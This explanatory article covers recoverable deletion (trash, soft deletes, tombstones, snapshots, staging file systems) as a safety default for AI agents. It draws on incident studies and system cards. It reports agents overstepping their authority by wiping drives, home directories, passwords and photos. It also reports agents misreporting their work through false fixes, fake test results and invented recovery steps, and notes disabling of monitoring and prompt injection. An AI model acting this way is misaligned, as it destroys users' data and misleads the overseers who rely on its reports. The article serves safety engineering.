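# Recoverable deletion as a safety default for AI agents: trash, soft deletes, tombstones and retention windows

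## What recoverable deletion is

Recoverable deletion is any deletion that leaves enough behind to restore what was deleted. For example, a file moved to a desktop computer's recycle bin disappears from its folder, but its owner can still put it back. Databases, cloud services and backup systems have their own versions. A hard delete, by contrast, removes the data at once, with no built-in way to restore it.

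Designers accept the extra work mainly because people make mistakes. Google's *Soft delete*, a guideline for API designers, gives recovery from mistakes as the overriding reason for the feature. Manning's textbook chapter *Soft deletion* describes permanent removal as "a bit too extreme" for many situations. AI agents now make the same kind of mistakes, and they can make many before anyone checks.

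### An agent tidies a folder

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by issuing commands or calls to software, often without a person approving each one. The model itself only takes in and produces text, so it needs a harness, the program that carries out its requests and returns the results. Each request to run a command, edit a file or use an outside service is a tool call. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the popular formula "agent = model + harness". It separates the harness from the "scaffolding", the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The program that runs the tool calls is the important part for deletion, because it can also stop and ask the user first.

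Tidying a folder is now an ordinary job for an agent. Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office work, on 12 January 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026). The user gives it access to a folder. Anthropic's announcement, *Cowork* (2026), lists sorting and renaming the files in a downloads folder as a typical task. The announcement also warns that the agent can delete local files if instructed to, and that it may misread its instructions.

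Suppose a user asks such an agent to tidy the downloads folder and throw out duplicates. The harness passes the request to the model, which responds with a tool call to list the folder. The harness runs the call and returns a few hundred file names, including "invoice.pdf" and "invoice (1).pdf". The model treats the second file as a copy of the first and issues a call to delete it, which the harness runs, perhaps after asking the user. But browsers add "(1)" to any download whose name is already taken, so the second file may well be next month's invoice.

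How much harm this mistake does depends on what the delete call did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, distinguishes a harness's built-in tools from its shell tool. The built-in tools cover fixed operations such as reading or editing a file, while the shell tool passes any command to the operating system. Through the shell, the agent could remove the invoice with `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python that calls `os.remove`. Zhong and colleagues list all of these and add that there are countless alternatives. A safeguard on one of these methods doesn't protect against the others.

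The routes open to an agent are part of its action space, which Stein (2026) defines as the set of actions an agent can take in the world. In *How are AI agents used?*, written at the UK AI Security Institute, Stein argues that an agent's tools determine its action space. An agent that can only list and read files cannot delete the invoice. An agent with a shell has every route, with whatever permissions the user has. Action spaces have been growing. Stein estimates from download counts that tools that change something outside the model rose from 27% of agent tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

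### Three states

Under recoverable deletion, an item is in one of three states: live, deleted but restorable, or purged. A deleted item can be restored to the live state until it is purged, which permanently destroys its data.

Under Google's guideline, the delete call must only mark the item as deleted. The service records on the item when it was deleted and when it will be permanently removed. Ordinary listings leave the item out, but requesting it by name still returns it. An agent that lists the folder again to check its work will therefore see much the same thing as after a hard delete. An "undelete" call restores the item. Google calls permanent removal "expunge". It uses "purge" in a companion guideline, *Criteria-based delete*, for a bulk operation that deletes everything matching a filter, and advises most services not to offer that operation.

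Two of these rules matter more for an agent than for a person. First, a repeated delete leaves the item restorable. Software tends to resend a call when it can't confirm that the first one went through, and under Google's rules a second delete either has no effect or returns a not-found response. Second, the expunge call works on live items as well as deleted ones, so a single call can skip the recoverable state and remove a live item permanently. This is presumably one reason why Google requires a separate permission for expunging.

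Restoring needs a definition too, since putting a file back does not always put matters back. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration after an agent's action:

- a full record of the prior state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand;
- the party that wants to restore it must already be able to write that state back, without another person stepping in;
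- no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An invoice in the user's own trash normally meets all three requirements. But if its original folder feeds an accounting program that has already told a supplier no invoice arrived, the third fails, because restoring the file doesn't retract the message. The only remedy left is compensation, a further action that offsets an effect without exactly restoring the earlier state. A refund is the standard example. Waghmare and Sufi also point out that an audit log may satisfy the first requirement and neither of the others. Such a log can record everything the agent did without giving anyone a way to reverse it.

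### Four questions for any scheme

Schemes for recoverable deletion differ mostly in how they treat the middle state. Four questions separate them:

1. What survives the deletion?
2. Who can restore it?
3. How long does it last?
4. Who can purge it early?

If only the lost invoice's file name survives, the user learns what is missing but still has to ask the supplier for another copy. If only an administrator can restore files, the user has to find one. The retention window is the time between deletion and purge, and a 30-day window is of little use to someone who first looks for the invoice at tax time. Emptying the trash can end the window early, and an agent told to free up disk space has a reason to do so.

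An agent will rarely find these answers in a tool's description. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Under MCP, a tool's developer can attach hints, including whether the tool only reads data and whether it is destructive. Waghmare and Sufi observe that the hints do not directly specify an inverse action, who has authority to restore data, or a retention window. A tool marked as destructive might move data to a 30-day trash or delete it permanently.

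Six mechanisms recur in this field, and their names overlap in everyday use.

A soft delete marks data as deleted and hides it from normal use but leaves the content where it was. Trash is a place where deleted items are moved. The two terms overlap. In *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*, the computer vision software company Roboflow announced a Trash that holds deleted projects for 30 days. Users can restore projects from the Trash or empty it immediately.

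A tombstone is a marker that keeps deleted data from reappearing. Unlike trash, it isn't meant to help anyone recover that data. Some databases keep copies of the same data on several machines. If one machine is offline during a deletion, it still has the old copy when it returns, and the database could treat that copy as new data and spread it to the other machines again. Apache Cassandra's *Tombstones* explains that Cassandra prevents this by writing a time-stamped tombstone when data is deleted and removing it after a grace period. The grace period is 864,000 seconds (ten days) by default, according to Aiven's *Tombstones in Apache Cassandra*.

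A snapshot is a saved state of files or data that a system can restore. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent whose harness takes a snapshot at every step that changes files and gives the user a single command to undo changes. OpenDev also logs file operations, but the log covers only changes made through the agent's own tools, so the snapshots are meant to catch the rest. Snapshots generally have an advantage over trash because they are taken before a deletion and therefore work no matter how the files are deleted.

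Staging holds changes apart from the real data until someone commits or discards them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that works this way. If the tidying agent deleted the invoice on YoloFS, the file would disappear from the agent's view of the folder, but the original would stay in the live state until the user accepted the change.

A backup is a separate copy, usually made on a schedule and independently of any particular deletion. It is often vulnerable because of where it is stored. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* argues that backups in the same account and under the same roles as the agent are insufficient as a last resort, and describes copies that no user, agent or account administrator can alter or delete. Snowflake sells this kind of backup, but the argument applies to any agent whose permissions extend to its own backups.

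| Mechanism | What survives | Who can restore it | How long it lasts | Who can purge it early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft delete (Google) | The whole item, marked and hidden | Callers with permission to undelete | As the service decides: 30 days, say, or indefinitely | Holders of a separate expunge permission |
| Trash (Roboflow) | The whole item, moved | Users with permission to restore | 30 days | Users who can empty the trash |
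| Tombstone (Apache Cassandra) | A time-stamped marker | Nobody, from the marker alone | Ten days by default | Whoever can shorten the grace period |
| Snapshot (OpenDev) | The files as they stood at an earlier step | The user, with one command | As long as the snapshot store exists | Anyone who can delete that store |
| Staging (YoloFS) | The original, with the change held apart | The user, by discarding the change | Until the commit | The user, by committing |
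| Backup (Snowflake) | A separate copy | Whoever controls the backups | As the backup policy sets | Nobody, if the copy is write-once |

The last column matters most for agents. For example, OpenDev keeps its snapshots in a hidden directory in the user's home folder, so a shell command that runs with the user's permissions could probably delete them along with everything else.

### The proposal

The safety proposal is that an agent's ordinary "delete" should move an item to the recoverable middle state, and that the agent should be unable to purge it.

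Parts of this idea are already in circulation. The *AGENTS.md template*, a file of standing instructions that ships with the open-source agent OpenClaw, includes the line "Prefer trash over rm - recoverable beats gone forever." This is only advice, since the agent still has `rm` among its tools and may not follow the line. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, the blogger miclchen proposes a more ambitious version, a layer of software between the agent and every service it uses. The layer would turn emails into drafts and file deletions into moves to the trash, whatever the model intended, and would hold irreversible deletions until a person approved them. As miclchen notes, the ingredients are old. Databases have been able to roll back unfinished changes for decades, and programmers work every day with Git, which keeps earlier versions of their files.

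The alternative is to ask the user first. According to its product page, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* needs the user's approval before deleting anything. Asking helps when the user can spot the mistake at that point. With "invoice (1).pdf" the user probably can't, because the name looks like a duplicate to a person too. Recoverable deletion lets the user decide later, after noticing that the invoice is missing, and doesn't interrupt the agent. A system can combine the two approaches by requiring approval only for the purge.

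The proposal is aimed at mistakes. It is weaker against an agent that is trying to do damage, since such an agent would look for any irreversible channel its operators forgot to close. This is an objection that miclchen raises and takes seriously. The proposal also doesn't help once an agent has disclosed something, because a recipient can't unread a message.

Even for honest mistakes, recoverable deletion works only if every deletion route keeps the file recoverable and someone notices the loss before the retention window closes. If the agent's file tool moves an invoice to the trash but its shell still runs `rm`, whether the invoice can be recovered depends on which one the model uses. The user is also much less likely to notice a missing invoice in time if they handed over the folder so they could stop looking at it.

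## What agents destroy and how often it comes back

The main evidence on these losses comes from 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected for SOSP 2026, an operating systems conference. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are bug reports on GitHub. The rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). They cover 13 harnesses, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Code (97 reports) and OpenAI's Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

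They then sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses, meaning flaws with no demonstrated impact. The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, excluding reports that are unclear on the point being measured. The cause figures cover all 290 reports. The researchers worked through 100 reports by hand to define their labels, had an agent label all 290, checked its labels against their own on the first 100, and reviewed the rest manually. Since an agent made the first pass on 190 of the reports, small differences between categories shouldn't carry much weight.

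### Overwriting, deletion and leaks

Overwriting and similar writes made up 44% of the cases, deletion 39%, and leaks of secrets such as passwords and access keys 17%. In a typical overwrite, the agent replaced working code with placeholder stubs, emptied a file, or replaced real data with generated data. A trash folder doesn't help with overwrites, because the file stays in place and only its content is lost.

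The deletions include entire drives and home directories. In one case, Anthropic's Cowork copied 110 legal documents and then deleted the originals. The files it copied were iCloud placeholders for content stored online, so the copies were empty and the documents were lost.

In 42% of the cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on: 15% involved system files, 14% the user's other files and 13% secrets. Agents often have legitimate reasons to work outside the project, since programs keep their settings in the home directory and package managers install software for the whole machine. One agent trying to fix a missing header file removed the entire toolchain, the programs that turn source code into working software.

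### How much came back

Among cases where the report makes the outcome clear, 40% were unrecoverable (23% with total loss and 17% with partial loss). Another 31% were easy to recover from, for example with a single Git command, and 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring from a backup. The unrecoverable share probably includes some leaks, which a saved copy would not repair.

Recovery was generally easy only if someone had saved the work beforehand. Git protects only committed work, and partial losses often involved newer work. In one report, Claude Code ran `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes, and destroyed two days of work. In another, it deleted a project's `.git` directory, where Git stores its history, along with at least 76 commits that the user had not yet copied to another machine.

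### Agents that carry on and users who find out later

In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised. In the remaining 11%, which the study labels as lying, it claimed to have fixed bugs that it hadn't, produced fake test results or made up recovery steps. A bug report can hardly establish that an agent intended to deceive, but false claims cause the same practical problem either way. One user asked Claude Code to restructure some commits and lost all unstaged files. The agent then presented old files as the recovered ones and deleted everything a second time.

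Zhong and colleagues also tested whether agents notice damage. They built 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as a code formatter or a cleanup script, also destroyed files. Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini let the damage happen in 29 of 33 runs. In two of the other four, the agent asked the user first, and in two it failed to run the command. Codex asked in all 11 tasks whether it could run the command outside its sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a command can reach. But users would have seen only the command in the request, so they would have had little reason to refuse. The models date from early 2026 or before. Newer ones may well do better at reading a script before running it, but in three of the tasks the damage came from compiled programs, which left no script to read.

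In 83% of the reports, users noticed the problem at once. In 10% they found out later, and in 8% the affected user never did, mostly because a secret had leaked silently. Late discovery is a particular risk with code, because deleting a faulty piece can make the error messages disappear and look like a successful repair.

### Causes, and why approval fails

Zhong and colleagues trace each report to the model, the harness or the user, and often to more than one, so the counts overlap.

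| Where the failure lies | Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (168) | Wrong goal | 76 | Deletes files when asked to archive them |
| | Wrong scope | 50 | Deletes all project code when asked to delete only the files it created |
| | Incorrect tool use | 27 | Tries to delete a file named "~" and deletes the home directory, which has the same shorthand |
| | Ignored instruction | 38 | Discards three days of stashed work despite a written ban on the command |
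| | Instruction no longer in context | 28 | Rewrites Git history after the harness shortens a long session and drops the rule |
| | Prompt injection | 21 | Follows an attacker's text on a web page and leaks secrets |
| Harness (218) | Rigid policy | 130 | Allows every write inside the project, including to credential files |
| | Shell loophole | 77 | Blocks the built-in delete tool but lets the agent run `rm` |
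| | Filter blind to effects | 52 | Blocks `rm` but not a Python call that does the same |
| | Sandbox misfit | 41 | Blocks the project's own tests, so the user turns the sandbox off |
| User (105) | Automatic approval | 80 | Lets every action run without a prompt |
| | Uninformative prompt | 31 | Approves `python3 setup.py` without seeing what the script does |

The harness has the highest total, but this doesn't show that harnesses cause the most loss, because the 290 reports include the 83 weaknesses, and some reports are requests for better prompts or complaints about too many of them. The figures for instructions are more informative. A line such as OpenClaw's "prefer trash over rm" can fail because the model ignores it or because, in a long session, it drops out of the text the model receives. A better model would help only with the first problem.

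Approval prompts are supposed to catch what the other safeguards miss, but people who get too many stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Zhong and colleagues write that a session can produce hundreds of prompts, and that some users respond by switching on "YOLO mode", which runs every action without asking. In their test of 112 tasks, each with one file operation, Claude Code interrupted the user an average of 0.9 times per task, Copilot 1.3 times and Gemini 2.2 times. Codex averaged 0.4 because it asks only when a command has to run outside the sandbox. The researchers always chose "don't ask again" where they could, so a more careful user would see more prompts.

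Approval prompts are often hard to judge even for someone who reads them. Codex asked a user to approve a multi-part shell script to replace one word in one file, and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`. Accepting would have allowed any later edit with that command. Another user repeatedly approved `rm -rf` on configuration files without reading the prompts. Stricter rules can also backfire. A Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

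### What a sample of complaints can show

These percentages can't be read as rates per session, because nobody knows how many sessions produced the 290 reports. An agent might destroy a file once in a hundred sessions or once in a million. Claude Code has 97 reports and Copilot has 28, but that doesn't show Claude Code is more dangerous, since it may have more users who file public issues.

The sample also leans towards dramatic losses. In one, Google's coding agent Antigravity wiped a user's whole D: drive when asked to clear a project cache. Someone who restores a file with one command has little reason to write about it, so 40% is probably too high for agent mistakes in general. The 83% who noticed immediately is probably too high as well, since people can't report a loss they haven't discovered. The sample also omits prompts that users read carefully and refused, because people don't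 report those.

Still, a single well-documented report can prove that a failure is possible, so the collection is a good source for the kinds of loss a safeguard has to handle. Measuring how often those losses occur requires tests with a known number of runs.

### Measured rates

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the safety report for a family of three models, includes a test of accidental data destruction. OpenAI plants a user's changes and data in the task environment, where a careless agent would overwrite them, and scores how well the model avoids doing so. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three, scored 0.83, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The smaller Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. All four models scored much lower when they also had to complete the task correctly, with Sol and GPT-5.5 both falling to 0.44, Terra to 0.37 and Luna to 0.32. OpenAI made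 the conditions adversarial, so these scores don't measure failure rates in ordinary use.

OpenAI also describes a case from its own staff's use of Sol, in which a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, killed their running processes and force-removed working directories. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work might be gone. After the release, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had confirmed that GPT-5.6 wiped users' home directories in "a handful" of cases. The model was running with full access and no sandbox, and mishandled `$HOME`, the variable that stores the home directory's path.

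OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items. Without any rules on when to ask the user, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, in 0.0%. With a policy telling them when to get the user's approval, Sol and the two smaller models in its family also dropped to 0.0%. These results suggest that asking can prevent destructive actions, provided the user pays attention.

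The same card comes closest to giving a rate per task. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model redo the final turn with simulated tools, and used a monitor to grade the results. Astra received 34 flags for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, or about one in 1,600 tasks. Sol received 73, or about one in 740. This category includes disabling monitoring and uploading sensitive data as well as deleting cloud data without approval, so the number of flags for deletion alone must be lower. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The gap in flags between the models remained when OpenAI excluded those runs.

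Academic benchmarks give much higher figures, partly because they use older models and count smaller transgressions. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 7,500 trials on 500 harmless requests and counted how often an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files, including two junk files and the only copy of the production passwords. Three of four agents deleted the passwords. The harness made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source harness that asks before continuing. OpenHands completed slightly more of its tasks, though the comparison excludes its runs that timed out.

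These rates cover snooping in sensitive files as well as deletion, and they are probably somewhat too high. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of the automatic alarms proved false, all in one type of scenario. Qu and colleagues also found that stating the permitted scope in the prompt can hide the problem. On 76 paired scenarios, removing that statement raised Sonnet's rate in Claude Code from 3.9% to 15.8%. When the researchers varied the folders and the wording at the same time, the effect was much smaller, at 2.6 percentage points for another model. Real requests are often vague. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), another benchmark of harm during innocent coding tasks, counts "prepare the directory for a clean run" as a realistic user request, although an agent could read it far too broadly.

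How often agents delete files unasked also depends on the type of work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared each project's files before and after a run and counted every deletion that nobody had requested. When the task was to write code, agents made such deletions in at most 0.5% of runs. When the task was to delete files or move code between them, agents did so in 8% to 24% of runs in OpenHands and smolagents, another open-source harness, depending on the model. In some of these runs the agent presumably chose the wrong file, since one task asks it to find and remove a misplaced file among several that belong there. The benchmark tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen model, all well behind the current ones, but the contrast between the two kinds of work will probably hold for newer models.

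### What a recovery mechanism has to handle

Excluding leaks, overwriting accounts for 53% of the destructive cases in the public reports, so a trash that caught every deletion would still miss more than half of these cases. Recovering overwritten files requires keeping the old version whenever an agent changes a file. This takes more storage than a trash because agents rewrite files far more often than they delete them.

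The system has to copy files automatically, before the agent changes them. An agent that doesn't notice its mistake won't call an undo function, and the Cowork case shows that a copy the agent makes itself may be worthless. The user needs a way to restore files that doesn't rely on the agent's account of what happened. A list of changes would help a user who reviews the work late find a loss before the retention window closes.

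Protecting only the project folder would miss many of the cases in which harm spread outside it. The saved versions must also be stored where the agent can't delete them, unlike Git's history in the `.git` directory. Leaks need a different safeguard that blocks access to the secret before the agent reads it.

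## Trash folders and the commands that skip them

Most desktop computers already have one form of recoverable deletion, the trash. Apple put a wastebasket on the Lisa desktop in 1983 and a Trash on the Macintosh a year later, and Microsoft added the Recycle Bin in Windows 95. These folders rarely help when an agent deletes something, because files usually reach the trash through the graphical file manager, and agents mostly work through the shell.

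### How a file gets into the trash and back

The Linux trash system is the easiest to follow because its specification is public. The GNOME and KDE desktops once had separate trash systems. Ramendik, Faure and colleagues (2014) wrote the FreeDesktop Trash specification so that one program could list and restore what another had trashed.

Each user has a main trash directory, usually `~/.local/share/Trash`, with two subdirectories called `files` and `info`. When a user deletes "invoice.pdf" from the downloads folder, the file manager takes three steps:

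1. It picks a name that is still free in the trash and creates a small text file with that name in `info`, ending in `.trashinfo`.
2. It writes the invoice's original path and the time of deletion into that text file.
3. It moves the invoice itself into `files` under the chosen name.

To restore the invoice, the file manager reads the path from the text file and moves the invoice back. If the trash is on the same disk, both moves are quick even for a large file, because the system changes only the file's location in the directory tree and doesn't copy its contents.

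Creating the text file first prevents name collisions. The system won't create a file that already exists, so if two programs trash different files called "invoice.pdf" at the same moment, one of them has to pick another name. A file's name in the trash may therefore differ from its original name, and Ramendik and colleagues forbid programs to rely on the trash name when restoring the file. They don't specify what should happen if a new file has taken the original path, which is likely with agents because they often delete a file and write a new version in its place.

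Windows stores the same two pieces. It puts the content in a file whose name starts with `$R`, and the original path and deletion time in a matching `$I` file, according to the documentation for Velociraptor, a forensics tool. Mac users can drag an item out of the Trash or choose "Put Back", according to Apple's *Delete files and folders on Mac*.

### Other disks, full bins and emptying

Moving a file to the main trash can be slow if the file is on a different disk, since the system may have to copy the content. Ramendik and colleagues let a program copy the file anyway, keep a separate trash directory on the file's own disk, or decline to trash it. A program that declines must warn the user and get confirmation before erasing the file. Windows keeps a separate bin on each drive. USB sticks and network drives typically have none, according to Ask Leo!'s *Why Aren't Deleted Files Always Moved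 into the Recycle Bin?*, so files deleted there are gone immediately.

The Recycle Bin also has a maximum size. By default it was 10% of the first 40 GB of a user's disk quota and 5% of the rest, according to Microsoft's *What is the default size of the Recycle Bin* (2014), though later versions may differ. A user with 1,000 GB would get a bin of 52 GB. *Change Maximum Size for Recycle Bin in Windows 11*, a user guide, describes how Windows purges the oldest files to make room when the bin is full, so the retention window depends on how much the user deletes. Even an agent that used the bin properly could cause Windows to purge last month's documents by deleting a few large folders.

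If a file is too big for the Recycle Bin, Windows asks whether to delete it permanently. This protects someone deleting files by hand, but a program can switch off such confirmations. Microsoft's *IFileOperation::SetOperationFlags method (shobjidl_core.h)* lists another setting that partly overrides that choice and warns when Windows is about to destroy a file instead of recycling it, but the programmer has to turn it on.

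Systems differ in when they permanently delete trashed files. A Mac keeps local files in the Trash until the user empties it, unless the user has turned on automatic removal after 30 days. Items from iCloud Drive, Apple's online storage, are always removed after 30 days. Ramendik and colleagues recommend that programs eventually clean the trash automatically, but they don't specify a retention window. They also mention anecdotes of people who stored important documents in the trash and lost them when it was emptied.

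Microsoft changed its OneDrive file-synchronisation service in May 2026 so that files deleted on the web or on another device no longer appear in the computer's own bin, according to the University of Toronto's *Cloud-deleted files will no longer appear in local Recycle Bin or Trash* (2026). They are still in OneDrive's online bin, but a user who checks only the computer's bin may think they are lost.

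### Why shell commands delete for good

When a program asks the operating system to delete a file, the system removes the file's name from its folder and normally frees the space. A file goes to the trash only if the program moves it there instead. File managers do this, but `rm` and Python's `os.remove` delete the file directly.

Microsoft's *SHFileOperationW function (shellapi.h)* describes an older Windows function, since replaced, that deletes files permanently unless the programmer sets a flag to send them to the Recycle Bin. Microsoft recommends `DeleteFile` when a file must not go to the bin. O'Reilly's *Windows XP in a Nutshell* notes that the `del` command also bypasses the bin, and Microsoft still warns that a file deleted with `del` can't be retrieved.

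| Deletion route in Windows | What happens to the file |
|---|---|
| Delete key in the file manager | Moves to the Recycle Bin, if the drive has one and the file fits |
| `SHFileOperation` with the `FOF_ALLOWUNDO` flag | Moves to the Recycle Bin |
| `SHFileOperation` without the flag | Permanent deletion |
| `DeleteFile` | Permanent deletion |
| `del` | Permanent deletion |
| `rmdir /s /q` | Permanent deletion of a whole directory tree, without asking |

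The last of these wiped a photographer's drive in November 2025. Tassos M told The Register that he was using Antigravity to build a program that would sort photos into folders by rating (*Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence*, 2025). He had turned on Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking. The agent set out to clear the project's cache. According to AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D*, it ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which targeted the whole drive instead of the cache folder. Attempts to recover the files largely failed, but Tassos M had most of them backed up on another drive.

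Fudzilla quotes the agent as blaming the `/q` option for bypassing the Recycle Bin, but according to Microsoft's reference page for the command, `/q` only turns off the confirmation prompt. The command deletes permanently with or without `/q`, so a user who believed the agent might drop the option and expect the next mistake to be recoverable. The command probably also destroyed anything already in the Recycle Bin on D:, since each drive has its own bin.

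In July 2026 another Antigravity user reported a similar loss on Google's developer forum, in a post titled *CRITICAL BUG*. The command was `rmdir /s /q \`, where the lone backslash means the top of the current drive, in this case C:.

Macs have the same gap. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete temporary Office files. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files, using terminal commands that skipped the Trash. He got them back because iCloud still had them under its 30-day retention. iCloud was a better safeguard than the Trash because it kept the photos regardless of how they were deleted from the Mac.

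### Replacing `rm` with a trash command

One remedy is to give the agent a shell command that moves files to the trash. On Linux, the trash-cli package provides `trash-put`, and GNOME comes with `gio trash`. Programs can also call a library, such as the Perl module *File::Trash::FreeDesktop* on MetaCPAN. But the agent still has to choose the safe command every time, which is also the weakness of OpenClaw's instruction to prefer trash.

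A user can make `rm` itself run the trash command, usually with an alias, a shorthand that the shell expands when someone types it. But bash, a common shell, ignores aliases by default when it runs a script. A substitute program named `rm`, placed where the shell looks first, works in scripts too, but build scripts delete thousands of temporary files, which would fill up the trash. Unlike `rm`, `trash-put` also doesn't need the `-r` option to delete a folder, so a command that would have failed harmlessly may now remove one.

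Neither method affects programs that delete files directly, as `os.remove` does. For example, `git clean` removes files that Git isn't tracking, and the copying tool `rsync`, when run with `--delete`, removes anything in the destination that is missing from the source.

Another problem is that the main trash on Linux is inside the user's home directory, so a command that wipes the home directory also wipes the trash. When GPT-5.6 wiped users' home directories, it had been trying to point `$HOME` at a temporary directory, according to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, that Willison (2026) reproduced. Any copies these users had already moved to the trash would have been lost too, unless they were on another disk. *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that OpenAI's planned fixes included revised instructions and stronger guidance on permissions.

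Some older trash systems caught deletions more thoroughly with a preloaded library, which Ramendik and colleagues mention as one way to implement their specification. The operating system loads this library into each program before the standard one, so it can turn the program's delete requests into moves. This covers `rm`, `find` and Python, but misses programs that have the standard functions built in or call the kernel directly. A safeguard that covers every program has to be part of the file system itself, like the staging in YoloFS.

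### Losing a file without deleting it

Even a trash folder that caught every deletion would not save overwritten files, and overwriting was the most common kind of damage in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Moving a file can overwrite another one, which is how Anuraag Gupta lost his work. The AI Incident Database dates the loss to 21 July 2025. Gupta, a product manager at the security company Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, and asked it to move all the files from a coding folder to a new one.

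According to Gupta's own post-mortem, as retold in WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and moved the files to a folder that didn't exist. When the destination of a move isn't an existing folder, the system can treat it as a new name for the file. By Gupta's account, each file in turn took the missing folder's name and replaced the previous one. Only the last file survived, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*.

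The agent never issued a delete command, so replacing `rm` with a trash command would have changed nothing. A harness that defaulted to `mv -n`, which on Linux does not overwrite existing files, might have helped. Checking that the folder existed before the first move would also have worked.

A Cursor user lost 883 files in much the same way. According to the forum post *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, the agent wrote a renaming script for bash but ran it in zsh, a shell with slightly different rules. Presumably the new names came out incomplete and many files ended up with the same name. The user looked for local snapshots and found none.

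Writing to a file can destroy its content just as quickly. In Python, opening a file in the ordinary writing mode empties it before the program has written anything, so a script that opens a file this way and only then reads the old text will find nothing. This seems to be what happened to _Z11, a user of Google's forum, in *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*. Antigravity's Undo button didn't bring the files back, although the person who replied on the forum couldn't reproduce the problem. _Z11 suggests the agent should write the new version to a temporary file and then swap it in. That would prevent the script from accidentally emptying the file, but the swap still discards the old version, so the harness would also have to save a copy of it.

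### What checkpoints leave out

Several coding agents do save copies as checkpoints, which are snapshots the harness takes during a session. Anthropic's *File checkpointing* describes how this works in the software kit for building agents on Claude Code. The harness backs up a file before the agent changes it with the built-in Write, Edit or NotebookEdit tools. Every user prompt that starts a turn marks a point to which the files can be restored, so a typical overwrite can be undone.

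A rewind normally doesn't undo file changes made by shell commands such as `sed -i`, which edits text in place. The exception is a file that a tool such as Write or Edit also changed in the main conversation, presumably because the harness then has a copy of it. A rewind also doesn't undo edits by subagents, the helpers to which an agent hands parts of its task. Anthropic's guide for Claude Code users includes the same warning about shell commands.

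Trash folders miss most deletions by coding agents. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found that only Cursor had a dedicated delete tool. Claude Code's built-in tools, for example, can read, write, edit and search files but not delete them, so the agent normally has to use the shell. A company could make a delete tool use the trash, but the other five harnesses had no such tool to change. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)*, the documentation for another coding agent, lists `rm` and `mv` as examples of commands that its checkpoints don't track, so they wouldn't track an Antigravity-style deletion or a Gemini-style overwrite made with those commands.

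Amazon's coding agent Kiro has an experimental checkpoint feature for the command line that keeps a shadow repository, a second Git history separate from the user's own. Git compares the files themselves, so the shadow repository can in principle record changes made by shell commands. But according to Kiro's documentation, it covers only the working directory, which would have excluded most of Tassos M's drive. Kiro also deletes the shadow repository when the session ends, so a user who discovers the loss after that has no checkpoint to restore.

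## File systems that stage and version an agent's changes

Trash commands and checkpoints miss some deletions because they depend on which program deletes the file. But every program, from `rm` to a compiled build tool, has to go through the file system to delete or overwrite a file, so the file system can always keep the old content.

### Two early designs

The idea is much older than AI agents. Santry, Feeley and colleagues (1999), in *Deciding when to forget in the Elephant file system*, noted that a trash folder doesn't save overwritten data and gives very little protection to a file deleted just before someone empties the trash. Their file system, Elephant, wrote each change to a new place on the disk and left the old data alone, a technique called copy-on-write. Deleting a file removed it from the current view of its folder but didn't free its space. Users could retrieve a file or folder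 as it stood at an earlier time.

Keeping everything would eventually fill the disk, so users chose one of four policies for each file or folder:

- Keep One stores only the current version, like an ordinary file system. It suits files that are easy to recreate.
- Keep All stores every version.
- Keep Safe makes every change reversible for a fixed "second-chance interval", such as seven days.
- Keep Landmarks does the same and also keeps important older versions. Users can mark these, and the system guesses at others, such as the last version in a burst of edits.

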